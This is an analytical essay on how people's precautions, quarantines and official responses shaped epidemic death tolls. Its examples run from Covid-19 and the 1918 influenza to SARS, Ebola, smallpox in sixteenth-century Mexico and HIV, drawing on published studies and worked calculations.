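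A short calculation roughly reproduces the 800,000 figure. About 68% of Americans were vaccinated before their first infection. Without the vaccine, about 0.5% of them would have died when they caught the virus in 2021, and vaccination prevented roughly three quarters of those deaths. In a population of 332 million, that is about 847,000 lives saved. The full model's estimate is slightly lower, partly because the Omicron variant, which spread from late 2021, was less deadly.

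Delay also looks more valuable in the later model than in Atkeson's first one. Even without a vaccine, the reaction keeps deaths to 1.98 million, compared with 3.35 million in an epidemic with vaccines but no reaction. The infection fatality rate was about 1% in 2020, 0.5% in 2021 and 0.15% for people without immunity who caught Omicron, so those who caught the virus later were less likely to die from it. But the 3.35 million figure is an extreme comparison, because it includes a peak of more than 60,000 deaths a day, and Atkeson and Kissler think people would have reacted to that whatever their governments did.

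The economist Coady Wing points out in a published comment that the scenarios also depend on values Atkeson and Kissler chose because they fitted the data. Other values might fit as well and give quite different results for events that never happened. Wing did find it reassuring that the model's estimate of deaths prevented by vaccines was close to that of a separate study, which compared states that vaccinated at different speeds. The study estimated that vaccines had prevented about 139,000 deaths by the second week of May 2021, and the model gives about 127,000.

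Before Covid-19, few experts expected people to keep a fast-spreading respiratory disease in check until a vaccine was ready. Atkeson and Kissler cite a 2006 model of pandemic influenza in which vaccines had almost no effect if vaccination began more than 120 days after the world's first case. Covid-19 vaccines took more than a year and still saved many lives. This also depended on luck. Wing notes that if Omicron had appeared sooner, most people would have caught the virus before they could get vaccinated. Many people also delayed or refused vaccination, and according to Atkeson and Kissler, this hesitancy and the slower pace of vaccination in the second half of 2021 led to another 273,000 deaths.

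### Would people have reacted more to a deadlier disease?

In both Atkeson's formula and that of Weitz and colleagues, a disease ten times as deadly levels off at the same number of deaths a day, as Sumner's argument requires. But this result assumes that people respond to deaths rather than infections. It is hard to distinguish the two responses using data from a disease with a constant fatality rate, because deaths are then a fixed proportion of earlier infections.

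Comparing countries doesn't solve this problem. By 2022, New Zealand had lost about 10 people per million to Covid-19, while Britain and the United States had each lost more than 2,000. In a model fitted to data from 131 countries, responsiveness, meaning how readily a country takes precautions when the danger rises, accounted for about three quarters of the variation in death rates. Neither hospital capacity nor the strictness of official policy explained most of it. The model's average error was 66% of the mean, compared with 551% when it left out people's reaction to danger.

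However, the link between responsiveness and deaths is partly circular. The researchers estimated responsiveness from each country's infections and deaths, and in models of this kind, a less responsive country necessarily has more deaths at the plateau. The study is better evidence that reactions shaped the epidemic than it is of why countries differ. All 131 countries also faced the same disease, so the comparison can't show how any of them would have responded to a deadlier one.

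Omicron comes closer to testing whether people respond to deaths or to case numbers, because the fatality rate changed within one country. In the United States, infections rose much higher than in earlier waves, while deaths rose far less. Atkeson and Kissler take this as evidence that people respond to deaths. But Omicron also infected people who were already immune to earlier variants, and many people felt safer after vaccination, so infections might have surged even if people had been responding to case numbers. Omicron was also milder than earlier variants, so we can infer little from people's willingness to relax about how much further they would have withdrawn from a deadlier virus.

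Differences between age groups offer another test. In New York City in the spring of 2020, the infection fatality rate above age 75 was almost eighty times that of adults aged 18 to 45, according to Rickards and Kilpatrick. If private caution had fully offset this difference, old and young would have died at about the same rate, but the old died at far higher rates. Atkeson and Kissler report that a substantially smaller share of people over 65 than of the whole population caught the virus before vaccines arrived, so the old did protect themselves to some extent, or others protected them. Caution therefore appears to rise with personal danger, but much less than proportionally. The test is imperfect because many old people live in care homes or depend on visitors, and can't reduce their own contacts very far.

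Comparisons between diseases also give little support to the idea that people cut their contacts more when a disease is deadlier. The 1918 influenza killed a larger share of humanity than Covid-19, yet Atkeson and Kissler cite estimates that the interventions of the time cut transmission by less than half and lasted less than 15 weeks. They call the weaker response a puzzle. It may be because few people in 1918 could work from home and nobody had reason to expect a vaccine within a year.

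Mpox (formerly monkeypox) shows the opposite pattern. The 2022 outbreak spread mainly through sex between men and rarely killed anyone, but many men had fewer partners for long enough to push R below 1. Atkeson and Kissler cite a study that counted 3,250 cases in Britain and estimated that an uncontrolled epidemic would have reached 169,400. Vaccinating men at risk also helped. The precaution was specific and affected a limited group, so it was probably easier to sustain than avoiding almost everyone. How much people do to avoid infection therefore depends heavily on how much they have to give up, as well as on how deadly the disease is.

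### Fatigue, politics and misjudged risk

To match the winter of 2020, Atkeson had to reduce κ to 37.5% of its original value late in the year. It then took about 2.7 times as many deaths to produce the same level of caution. Before allowing for immunity, the level at which deaths would settle rose from about 1,450 a day to about 3,900. Atkeson called this weaker response pandemic fatigue. *A Parsimonious Behavioral SEIR Model of the 2020 COVID Epidemic* attributes most of the surge in deaths at the end of 2020 in both the United States and Britain to this fatigue, and a smaller part to the new variant.

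The name may suggest more than the model can show. A lower κ means that people took fewer precautions for a given number of deaths, which could also happen if they expected to be safe soon. Atkeson and Kissler cite two papers arguing that people may have relaxed because effective vaccines were approaching. Which explanation is right matters for the next pandemic. If people simply tire, daily deaths from a disease with no vaccine in sight would rise over time, whereas people who relaxed because they expected a vaccine might stay careful for longer without that prospect.

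Some people can't afford to keep avoiding contact. *Lockdown during the COVID-19 pandemic* found that economic insecurity was a key reason some Brazilians opposed their country's lockdown. Opponents feared losing their jobs or businesses, and even supporters agreed that the government had failed to provide enough relief. People in this position would be more frightened of a deadlier disease, but they would still need an income.

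California and Florida became symbols of opposite policies in the United States, yet Atkeson and Kissler found that their death rates were strikingly similar after adjusting for age. But in a comment on their paper, the economist Thomas Philippon notes that death rates across American states varied by a factor of five, with Vermont's similar to Denmark's and Mississippi's similar to Russia's.

People can also misjudge a danger they have been told about. In the spring of 2020, New York City reacted late despite clear warnings from Italy a few weeks earlier, and up to a fifth of its population caught the virus in the first wave. Deaths in New York then seem to have changed behaviour elsewhere in the United States much more than deaths in Europe had.

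Wing also cites a survey from early 2021 in which the median American would have paid about $50 for a Covid-19 vaccination. Given the risk of death at the time and what people pay to avoid other dangers, it should have been worth about $2,700 to them. Some of the gap could be due to fear of side effects or needles, or the politics of vaccination, rather than misjudged risk.

Even people who know the risk can react badly if they plan over the wrong period. In a model by Espinoza, Saad-Roy and colleagues (*Adaptive human behaviour modulates the impact of immune life history and vaccination*), the first outbreak was much smaller when people looked two weeks ahead than when they looked much less or much further ahead. People who looked only a very short way ahead ignored most of the time they would lose to illness, while people who looked two months ahead gave little weight to an illness of a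 few days. But the model deals with the social contact people lose while ill, and a high risk of death should matter to them however far ahead they look.

### The cost of holding deaths down

The 60% fall in visits saved lives, but much of it also meant lost income for businesses and their workers. Unemployment in the United States rose from 3.5% in February 2020 to nearly 15% in April. If Goolsbee and Syverson are right, most of the trade would have been lost even without stay-at-home orders, so refusing to impose them would not have kept the economy running as normal.

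Stronger fear of infection would have done more economic damage. *The unequal effects of the health–economy trade-off during the COVID-19 pandemic* simulated the first wave with a model in which fear of infection cut demand in customer-facing industries by 14% at the peak. Making fear ten times as strong raised this to 77%. The model doesn't separate fear from official measures, so the 14% can't be attributed to fear alone. But the comparison gives some idea of the economic damage that might follow if a disease were ten times as deadly and people became ten times as cautious.

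Schoolchildren bore much of the burden, although the disease rarely threatened their lives. When closures peaked in the spring of 2020, about 1.5 billion pupils worldwide were out of school. *US COVID-19 school closure was not cost-effective, but other measures were* (2024) concludes that closing American schools was not worth the cost. Atkeson and Kissler think that cheap, widely available tests could have reduced the need to keep schools and workplaces closed for many months.

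People's mental health suffered as well. *Assessing concerns for the economic consequence of the COVID-19 response* surveyed about 10,500 people in Italy, Spain and Britain and estimated that around 43% of the population was at high risk of stress, anxiety and depression. This figure is a prediction linked to economic vulnerability and losses, not a count of diagnoses. It also doesn't show how many of these people would have been just as distressed by an epidemic that nobody tried to slow.

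For a deadlier disease, the main difference might be how long people have to keep up their precautions. At an R0 of 3, they have to cut transmission to a third of normal to hold R at 1, whether the disease kills 1% of those it infects or 10%. After a year at 1,450 deaths a day, about 16% of Americans would have been infected with the milder disease and 1.6% with the deadlier one. Immunity would then let transmission rise to about 40% of normal with the milder disease, but only to 34% with the deadlier one. The gap would keep widening as the milder disease spread. If a vaccine took five years, people facing the deadlier disease would have to keep most of their precautions for all five, and the economic damage would last as long.

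## Epidemics held back by quarantine and emergency mobilisation

A population can avoid years of precautions if it keeps a deadly disease out or eliminates it while few people have it. Some places have managed this when others facing the same virus did not.

### Samoa in 1918

In 1918 New Zealand governed Western Samoa, and the United States governed American Samoa nearby. Western Samoa admitted a ship that was carrying influenza, and the disease killed 19% to 22% of the population, the highest death rate on record for any country or territory in that pandemic. From 23 November, American Samoa held everyone who arrived by sea for five days before letting them ashore. It recorded no deaths from influenza, even after the virus arrived in 1920. At Western Samoa's death rate, it would have lost 1,500 to 1,800 of its roughly 8,000 people.

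These figures come from *Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008), which covers 11 jurisdictions. Four had a strict quarantine, meaning officials monitored all passengers and crew for at least a day before anyone could land.

| Place | Quarantine | Influenza arrived | Influenza deaths per 1,000 people |
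|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Strict, 5 days | 1920 | 0 |
| Tasmania | Strict, 7 days | August 1919 | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | Strict, 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Strict, 7 days | July 1921 | below 10 |
| New Zealand | None systematic | 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Partial | 1918 | 52 |
| Tahiti | Partial | 1918 | 190 |
| Western Samoa | None | 1918 | 220 |

Under a partial quarantine, passengers without symptoms could go ashore at once. Influenza symptoms take about two days to appear, so someone infected just before landing still looks healthy. A quarantine of five to seven days is long enough for that person to fall ill on board.

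Remoteness probably doesn't explain why the four places with strict quarantine did better, since the virus reached nearly every island in the South Pacific, as McLeod and colleagues point out. People in Western Samoa also lacked medical help and ran short of food, so quarantine isn't the only reason the two Samoas differed so much. Australia and New Zealand were more alike in wealth and medical care, and the gap between them was about threefold. New Zealand did far better without a systematic quarantine than Fiji did with a partial one, so local conditions mattered a great deal.

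It is harder to explain why so few people died when influenza did arrive, since there was still no vaccine or effective treatment. The virus may have become milder, as Tasmania's chief health officer thought, but McLeod and colleagues found no good data to confirm this. If it did, the islands were lucky, because the same quarantine would have achieved much less against a virus that stayed deadly.

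Many other countries tried to quarantine ships in 1918, but most failed. According to *Back to the Future*, a review of research on the 1918 pandemic, either the virus was already in the country or passengers without symptoms brought it ashore. Australia had acted before its first case. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions for Pandemic Influenza, International Measures* also describes practical advantages that islands had. Voyages were long, so an outbreak on board had often ended by the time a ship reached port, and officials could make ships anchor away from the shore.

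A few communities on the American mainland managed something similar. CIDRAP News' *Social distancing helped some cities endure 1918 pandemic* (2007) mentions seven small towns and institutions, including a tuberculosis sanatorium and a school for the blind, that strictly controlled who came in and had no deaths in the worst wave. Ordinary towns couldn't keep up such strict controls for long.

Air travel has since made isolation harder for islands too. By 2009 commercial airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and the Pitcairn Islands, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* calls timely quarantine unrealistic for most of them. But it is realistic for a government willing to stop nearly all passenger flights, as New Zealand did during Covid-19.

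A closed border that keeps a virus out protects people equally well however deadly the virus is. Small places that close their borders hardly change the global death toll, but they make a pandemic less likely to reach everyone.

### American cities in 1918

Large American cities couldn't seal themselves off, so they tried to slow the virus. *Nonpharmaceutical Interventions Implemented by US Cities During the 1918-1919 Influenza Pandemic* (Markel, Lipman and colleagues, 2007) covers 43 cities with about 23 million inhabitants. Between September 1918 and February 1919, influenza and pneumonia killed about 115,000 more people in these cities than in a normal season, or 500 per 100,000 inhabitants. Every city closed its schools, banned public gatherings, or made isolation and quarantine compulsory, and most did at least two of these. The most common combination, closing schools and banning gatherings,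 typically lasted four weeks.

Markel and colleagues measured each city's response time from the day its death rate passed twice the normal level to its first control measure. In the faster half of the cities, the median death rate in the worst week was 68 per 100,000, 46% lower than the 126 in the slower half. Total deaths were only 22% lower, at 451 per 100,000 compared with 580.

Two other studies from 2007 found the same pattern. Hatchett, Mecher and Lipsitch examined 17 cities and found that those that acted early had peaks about 50% lower, but also a greater risk of a large second wave, as CIDRAP News reported. In *The effect of public health measures on the 1918 influenza pandemic*, Bootsma and Ferguson fitted an epidemic model to weekly deaths in 16 cities and estimated that the measures reduced total deaths by perhaps 10% to 30%. They concluded that cities often introduced the measures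 too late and lifted them too early.

Temporary closures could not have done much better. If they end with the virus still around and no vaccine available, they can at best prevent the overshoot, meaning infections beyond the number needed for herd immunity. At an R0 of 2, that would reduce infections by 37%. The timing of the second waves fits this explanation, since Markel and colleagues found no city where deaths peaked again while its first set of measures was still in force.

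According to Bootsma and Ferguson, San Francisco, St Louis, Milwaukee and Kansas City had the most effective measures, which reduced transmission by up to 30–50%. Yet San Francisco and Kansas City had more deaths per head than the median city in Markel and colleagues' data. Cities also differed in other ways that affected mortality. Those with high death rates in 1917 tended to have more excess deaths in 1918.

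Grand Rapids, Michigan, acted 17 days after deaths began to climb and still had the lowest total of all 43 cities. St Paul, Minnesota, waited 35 days and did better than most. But Minneapolis, just across the river, closed more than three weeks before St Paul and had about a third fewer deaths per head.

### How well the 1918 evidence holds up

The deadliest wave began around Boston and spread west, so western cities had more time to prepare. They may also have met a weaker virus, or had residents already frightened by news from the east. Any of these could make early closures look more effective than they were. But high death rates also push officials to keep measures in place longer, which makes closures look less effective.

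Barro (2020), in *Non-Pharmaceutical Interventions and Mortality in U.S. Cities during the Great Influenza Pandemic*, tried to get around the second problem using data from 45 cities. He used each city's distance from Boston to predict how long it would keep its measures, and compared those predictions with its deaths. Longer measures clearly flattened the peak. A typical difference in duration lowered the ratio of deaths in the worst week to deaths in the average week from 4.6 to about 3.5. The same difference lowered total deaths by about 8%, which was not statistically significant. Barro thinks the measures may have been too short, or may have mainly delayed deaths. His method works only if distance from Boston didn't affect deaths in some other way, and distance predicted the measures less reliably in the analysis of total deaths than in that of peaks.

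In *Public Health Interventions and Mortality during the 1918 Influenza Pandemic*, Buckles, Coleman and Price compared cities within the same state to avoid comparing east with west. Using millions of death certificates read by computer, they compared each of four smaller cities in Ohio and Massachusetts that took no measures in the autumn of 1918 with a weighted average of similar cities in its state that did. Peak death rates in the four cities were 126%, 107%, 97% and 19% higher than in their comparison groups. In two of the comparisons, closures only delayed some of the deaths. *The medium term impact of non pharmaceutical* (2021), a study of the same closures, suggests that in the following years, too, lower immunity may have offset some of the early gains.

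The historian John Barry disputed the underlying data in *Comments on the nonpharmaceutical interventions in New York City and Chicago* (2007). He argued that New York, which Markel and colleagues ranked as the fastest city to act, never imposed a real quarantine. The only source for it was the health commissioner, whom Barry considered an unreliable political appointee, and the health department's detailed reports don't mention one. In Chicago, Barry found that the supposed early action was a ban on public funerals and orders for teachers to inspect pupils. The city closed its theatres and dance halls about three weeks later, when deaths were at their peak.

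Markel's team replied in *A Commentary on the JAMA Study's Interpretation of the Influenza Experiences*, published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). New York's sanitary code required doctors to isolate influenza patients once the city had made the disease reportable, and newspapers described doctors doing so. For Chicago, the team now counted an isolation order of 1 October as the first measure, five days later than the date it had used before, and found that the results hardly changed.

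The dispute affects the finding on total deaths more than this reply suggests. Markel and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.37 between slow action and total deaths, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Without New York and Chicago, the correlation recalculated from their table is 0.33. But if New York is ranked slowest, because it took none of the three measures, and Chicago's response is dated from 17 October, the correlation falls to about 0.25, which could be due to chance. The evidence for lower peaks is stronger, because Buckles and colleagues found them in cities outside this dispute.

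Nobody can now tell how much of the benefit came from the orders and how much from fear. Bootsma and Ferguson's analysis suggests that people reduced their contacts on their own when deaths were high. Hatchett told CIDRAP News that it matters less which of the two did more, because officials know that their actions can help slow the disease. But the difference matters for predicting how people would respond to a deadlier disease, because fear would probably grow with the danger, while the effect of a four-week closure would not.

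### SARS in 2003

SARS infected more than 8,000 people in about 30 countries between November 2002 and July 2003, and then stopped spreading. *Quarantine for SARS, Taiwan* (Hsieh, King and colleagues, 2005) counts 774 deaths. There was no vaccine or effective drug. *Public Health Interventions and SARS Spread, 2003* attributes the success in stopping the spread largely to the old methods of finding and isolating patients, quarantining their close contacts and protecting hospital staff from infection. The same methods ended a smaller outbreak in 2004 that began in a laboratory. Screening travellers on arrival found very few cases.

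This was possible because SARS patients became most infectious only days after they fell ill, so the disease easily met Fraser and colleagues' criterion for controllability. According to *Evaluation of Border Entry Screening for Infectious Diseases in Humans*, people did not seem to spread it at all before they had symptoms.

Hsieh and colleagues found that quarantining healthy contacts in Taiwan helped indirectly, because doctors detected SARS sooner in people who were already in quarantine and so could isolate them sooner. The separation itself should do little good if contacts can't infect anyone until they fall ill.

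Containing even a controllable virus could strain a large city. When cases rose steeply in Beijing in April 2003, hospitals ran short of beds and isolation rooms, and many patients had no known contact with an earlier case. According to *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome, Beijing, 2003*, the authorities quarantined more than 30,000 people, built a large new hospital and closed schools and entertainment venues. Because they took these measures at about the same time, the effect of the closures alone is unclear.

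Luck also played a part. A few SARS patients each infected many others, which epidemiologists call superspreading. *Superspreading SARS Events, Beijing, 2003* argues that most countries that had a case but no epidemic were spared mainly because no superspreading happened there. Some may have been less prepared than their record suggests. Luck is a weaker explanation for Beijing, which had superspreading and still ended its outbreak.

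The severity of SARS also helped, because it made chains of infection easier to trace. But containment of this kind mostly makes large pandemics rarer. If a virus escapes containment, the earlier effort does little to reduce the eventual death toll, unless it delayed the spread long enough for a vaccine to be developed.

### Ebola in West Africa

Ebola also spreads mainly from people who are visibly ill and from the bodies of those who have died. In July 2014 a traveller from Liberia brought it to Lagos, Nigeria's largest city. *Ebola in West Africa* (Frieden and Damon, 2015), an account by two CDC officials, reports that Nigeria used staff from its polio programme, opened a treatment unit within 14 days, identified more than 800 contacts and made 19,000 home visits to check on them. Nineteen more people caught the disease before the outbreak ended.

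In Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, Ebola spread for months before a response on the necessary scale began. Near the peak of the crisis in Liberia and Sierra Leone, *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected for the CDC how many cases the two countries would have if nobody did more to stop the disease and communities didn't change their behaviour. The projected total was 550,000 cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases, according to CDC's *Questions and Answers*.

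The three countries had reported 22,092 cases by 25 January 2015, according to *Ebola Virus Disease Epidemic* (2015), about a twenty-fifth of the projected 550,000. This is a fairer comparison than one with the 1.4 million projection, which includes an allowance for unreported cases. The epidemic ended in 2016 with roughly 28,600 recorded cases.

The projection was too high partly because the model assumed a constant growth rate. The CDC expected about 8,000 reported cases by the end of September. To reach 550,000 less than four months later, cases had to keep doubling every 18 days. If the growth rate had halved at the start of October, the total would have been about 66,000, which closes over 90% of the gap. Even a partial change in behaviour could therefore make the projection far too high.

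Liberia's epidemic may have begun to decline before the projection was published. *Evaluating Subcriticality during the Ebola Epidemic in West Africa* reports that Liberia's weekly confirmed cases peaked in the first week of September, before most of the foreign help arrived. If that date is right, Liberians' own precautions and the earlier relief work did much to stop the growth. But *Modeling the 2014 Ebola Virus Epidemic*, which used total official case counts, estimated that each case still infected more than two others until the middle of October. It also estimated that people's contact networks thinned by about 19% over the year, but did not separate the effect of private caution from that of official measures.

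Safer burials and isolation probably accounted for most of the reduction in transmission, whoever organised them. In the CDC's model, the epidemic would shrink once about 70% of patients were effectively isolated and the dead were buried safely. The US government paid for burial teams, first in Liberia and later in Sierra Leone, while CDC staff looked for safe burial methods that mourners would accept. Liberian officials and community leaders found places to isolate the sick until treatment units were ready.

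Foreign aid probably mattered more in Sierra Leone, where confirmed cases did not peak until the last week of November, and in stopping the remaining outbreaks. The United States sent 3,000 military personnel, and the African Union sent nearly 1,000 staff. Frieden and Damon, who ran the CDC's response and so were not neutral judges of it, report that rapid-response teams in remote parts of Liberia halved the time needed to control an outbreak and doubled patients' chances of survival.

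Assigning each cause a percentage of the gap would be misleading, because the percentages depend on which cause we count first. If the growth rate had halved twice, the projected total would have fallen from 550,000 cases to 66,000 and then to 23,000, close to the number reported. If local action caused one halving and foreign aid the other, whichever we counted first would be credited with preventing 484,000 cases and the other with only 43,000, although both slowed the epidemic by the same proportion.

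### Judging a forecast that people act on

The CDC's projection depended on a condition that did not hold, so the 25-fold gap between projected and actual cases measures neither the projection's error nor the number of cases the response prevented. Frieden and Damon say that the worst-case figures helped bring about the large international response. To the extent that they did, the projection helped keep cases below the number it projected.

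A forecast is better tested by comparing the outcome with what it projected for the response that actually happened. The same CDC model projected 10,000 to 27,000 cases in Liberia by 21 January 2015 if the response grew quickly, and Frieden and Damon put the true number at 8,500 to 24,000. The two ranges match well, though both are wide. The match doesn't confirm the model's explanation of why the epidemic slowed, because the modelled measures began in late September, after Liberia's confirmed cases had peaked.

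Other forecasters also struggled. *Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* projected that the epidemic would not peak before the end of 2014 and that better contact tracing and infection control would not be enough to stop it. Unlike the CDC's model, the one in *Ebola cases and health system demand in Liberia* allowed behaviour, hospital care and burials to change over time. *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase* (Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues, November 2014) reported that models still gave conflicting results on whether Liberia's epidemic was slowing down.

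Successful containment can also weaken the response to the next disease. Fox, a researcher in health policy, argued in May 2020 that people remembered some earlier outbreaks as cases of overreaction, or as diseases that simply went away. SARS went away partly because health workers worked hard to stop it, but remembering it this way may have given governments a false sense of security when Covid-19 appeared.

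## Epidemics in which the response failed or came too late

Nigeria stopped Ebola in 2014 because its health workers knew the disease, could see who was ill and had staff ready to trace contacts. When smallpox reached Mexico in 1520, nobody there had encountered it before. HIV spread undetected for decades. Britain acted late against Covid-19 despite several weeks of warning.

### Mexico, 1520 to 1576

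A Spanish expedition from Cuba brought smallpox to the coast near Veracruz in the spring of 1520. By September the disease had moved about 150 miles inland, and in September or October it reached Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica, who ruled the Aztec empire. Cuitlahuac, whose forces had driven Hernán Cortés out of the city that summer, died of smallpox around the end of November after 80 days as ruler. When Cortés came back in January 1521, many warriors were still too weak to fight.

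*Spanish and Nahuatl Views on Smallpox and Demographic Catastrophe in the Conquest* (McCaa, 1995) reports that several months passed between the outbreak on the coast and the first cases in the capital. That was enough time to close roads or isolate the sick, but the Mexica didn't know what was coming, and their language, Nahuatl, had no word for smallpox.

Historians disagree about how many people died. In 1993 Francis Brooks argued that the epidemic was mild, like those in Europe at the time, and that the accounts of mass death came from one Franciscan friar, Toribio de Motolinía, who had modelled his story on the plagues of Egypt. McCaa found sources that can't depend on Motolinía. In August 1520, almost four years before the friar reached Mexico, a Spanish judge reported that smallpox had done great harm. Native annals record that several rulers died of smallpox, and one chronicle lists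 the disease as the main event of 1520 without mentioning the conquest.

McCaa also traced the most extreme figure, that more than half the people died in most provinces, to a corrupted copy of Motolinía's work. Motolinía actually wrote that half died in some provinces and a little less in others. One of Cortés's soldiers later testified that smallpox and measles had killed more than a quarter of the native population. McCaa thinks no precise figure is possible, but he puts the toll below half and the impact at several times that of smallpox in Europe.

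Later epidemics were probably worse. *Smallpox and catastrophe*, a University of Minnesota outline of the debate, ranks those of 1545 and 1577 above that of 1520. Rodolfo Acuña-Soto and colleagues estimated in 2002 that the 1545 epidemic killed 5 million to 15 million people, and that the one that began in 1576 killed about 2 million more, roughly half of the remaining population.

People at the time called the disease *cocoliztli*, a Nahuatl word for pestilence. Teaching materials from Virginia Tech list nine such epidemics between 1545 and 1613 and describe the disease as probably a haemorrhagic fever, one that causes bleeding. Other historians have identified the epidemic of 1576 as typhus. In 2018, geneticists studying people buried during the 1545 epidemic found DNA from a *Salmonella* bacterium that causes enteric fever. Their method could not detect RNA viruses, which include most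 of those that cause haemorrhagic fever, so the bacterium may not have been the main cause of death.

Estimates of the total population loss depend on how many people are assumed to have lived in Mexico before the conquest. *When half of the population died* (2004) estimates that the population fell from between 15 million and 30 million in 1519 to 2 million in 1600, a drop of 87% to 93%, and attributes 60% to 70% of the deaths to haemorrhagic fevers. The historian Ángel Rosenblat thought Mexico had only about 4.5 million people in 1519. With the same figure for 1600, the drop would be 56%. Any estimate in millions of the deaths from an early epidemic has the same uncertainty, because it starts from a guess about the population.

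### Immunity, conquest and the loss of carers

Smallpox struck all ages at once in Mexico, whereas in Spain nearly everyone caught it as a child, so the adults were immune. McCaa calculates that if children made up a third of the population, this difference alone would have made the death rate about three times as high as in Europe. There is no proof that native Mexicans also had weaker inherited defences. A more cautious hypothesis is that they were genetically very similar to one another, so a virus that had adapted to one person would already be adapted to the next.

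The effects of disease and conquest are hard to separate because each made the other worse. Smallpox killed commanders and experienced soldiers, which helped the Spaniards win the war. Forced labour and hunger then weakened the survivors. The people of Tlaxcala were allies of the Spaniards and escaped the siege that destroyed Tenochtitlan, but their population still collapsed. This suggests that disease could do most of the damage without a Spanish conquest, although many Tlaxcalans fought and died in Cortés's army. On the Caribbean island of Hispaniola, the native population had collapsed before smallpox first arrived in 1518. This suggests that exploitation could also do a great deal of damage by itself, though other infections may have come earlier.

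Conquest probably had its largest effect on the recovery. A population that loses half its people must grow 2.3% a year to regain its size within 30 years, roughly the interval between the great epidemics. Few societies before modern medicine grew that fast even in good times. With forced labour, broken families and poor harvests, Mexico had little chance of recovering before the next epidemic.

The loss of carers is the most relevant evidence on whether the response shrank as deaths rose. Motolinía wrote that because everyone fell ill together, people could not nurse one another and nobody was left to make bread. Another friar, Bernardino de Sahagún, reported that some died only of hunger. Nursing keeps smallpox patients fed, warm and hydrated while they fight the virus, though it can't cure them.

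McCaa illustrates this with an epidemic among the Hopi of Arizona in 1898 and 1899. Of 421 Hopi with smallpox who accepted nursing, 24 (6%) died. In a settlement about half as large that declined it, 163 people (74%) died. The groups chose whether to accept nursing, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap.

Suppose that these two death rates apply in a village, and that one healthy person can nurse four sick ones. If 80% of the villagers are ill at once, everyone gets care and 6% of the sick die. If 90% are ill, the healthy 10% can nurse fewer than half of the sick, and about 44% of the sick die. The slightly larger outbreak therefore kills about eight times as many people. Böttcher and colleagues modelled a similar breakdown, but in their model the loss of care raises the number of infections instead of the death rate.

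People learned between epidemics. Survivors of smallpox were immune and could nurse others in the next outbreak, and native communities adopted better ways of caring for the sick. When measles arrived in 1531, friars warned people in advance not to bathe or use other harmful remedies, and Motolinía thought this was one reason fewer died. But immunity to smallpox did not protect people against *cocoliztli*, and each new disease struck a smaller, poorer population that knew nothing about it.

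### HIV: a response that came late and stayed incomplete

American doctors described the first cases of AIDS in June 1981. HIV, the virus that causes it, had been spreading in central Africa since the early twentieth century. Without treatment, an infected person lives for about ten years and feels well for most of that time. If infections double every year, they grow about a thousandfold in ten years.

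UNAIDS estimates that about 44 million people had died of AIDS-related illnesses by the end of 2024. *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (Wood, Wit and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier WHO estimate of 27 million to 48 million. Yet economists who studied sexual behaviour in the 1980s and 1990s found that people responded to the danger.

*The Responsiveness of the Demand for Condoms to the Local Prevalence of AIDS* (Ahituv, Hotz and Philipson, 1996) used a survey that followed young Americans over several years. Condom use rose with the prevalence of AIDS in a person's state, and the response grew stronger over time. In the most responsive groups, a rise of "1 percent" in prevalence made people up to 50% more likely to use a condom. The "1 percent" probably means one percentage point, which was a very large rise at the time. The researchers took this response as evidence that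 epidemics limit themselves.

In standard epidemic models, an uninfected person's risk of infection rises as the disease becomes more common. Philipson (1999) argued in *Economic Epidemiology and Infectious Diseases* that this risk can fall instead if people become cautious fast enough.

Data from San Francisco suggest a weaker response. Auld (2006), in *Estimating Behavioral Response to the AIDS Epidemic*, followed gay men there during the 1980s. When prevalence rose by 10%, the average man cut his risky behaviour by about 5%, a prevalence elasticity of about 0.5. At that rate, a hundredfold rise in prevalence would cut risky behaviour to a tenth. But each remaining risky act would be a hundred times as likely to involve an infected partner, so the danger to an uninfected man would still be ten times as high as before. The danger would fall as prevalence rose only if the elasticity were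 above 1.

An elasticity below 1 can still stop the growth of an epidemic, but only at a high level. Let P₀ be the prevalence at which people start to react, and e the elasticity. If transmission falls in proportion to risky behaviour, the reproduction number reaches 1 when prevalence is

P₀ × R0^(1/e).

Suppose R0 is 4, within the range that Fraser and colleagues gave for HIV, and people start to react when 1% are infected. With an elasticity of 1, prevalence stops rising at 4%. With an elasticity of 0.5, it stops at 16%, or a little lower because infected people can't catch the virus again. So even if people respond strongly, here by cutting their risky behaviour by three quarters, a large part of the population can still become infected.

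A fall in average risky behaviour can also be misleading, because the people most likely to spread infection may change least. Auld found that men at high risk cut back less than men at low risk. Imagine a population in which a tenth of the people have ten partners a year and everyone else has one, and people pair at random in proportion to how many partners they seek. If the people with one partner halve their number and those with ten cut theirs by a fifth, the average falls by 34%, but R falls by only 8%. If the people with ten partners don't change at all, R rises by 23% even though the average still falls, because they now meet each other more often. The economist Michael Kremer described this effect in 1996.

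### Why the response looked weak in Africa

Researchers could find hardly any behavioral response to HIV in much of sub-Saharan Africa. Risky sex tended to be more common in areas with more HIV. Oster (2012) points out in *HIV and sexual behavior change* that the risky sex may have caused the higher HIV rates, since HIV spreads faster where people have more partners.

Oster got around the problem by using distance from the virus's origin in what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. HIV took time to spread, so places further away should have less of it for reasons unrelated to how people there behave. Applying this method to surveys from 14 countries between 2001 and 2007, Oster found that a doubling of prevalence reduced married people's chance of having several partners by 20%, and of having several partners without using condoms by 30%. The study found no significant change among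 unmarried people.

The 30% fall is almost exactly what Auld's elasticity of 0.5 implies for a doubling of prevalence. So married Africans may have reacted about as strongly as gay men in San Francisco, although the two studies measured different kinds of behaviour. Oster's estimate assumes that distance from the Congo affects sexual behaviour only through HIV. Premarital sex before the epidemic showed no link with distance, which supports this assumption.

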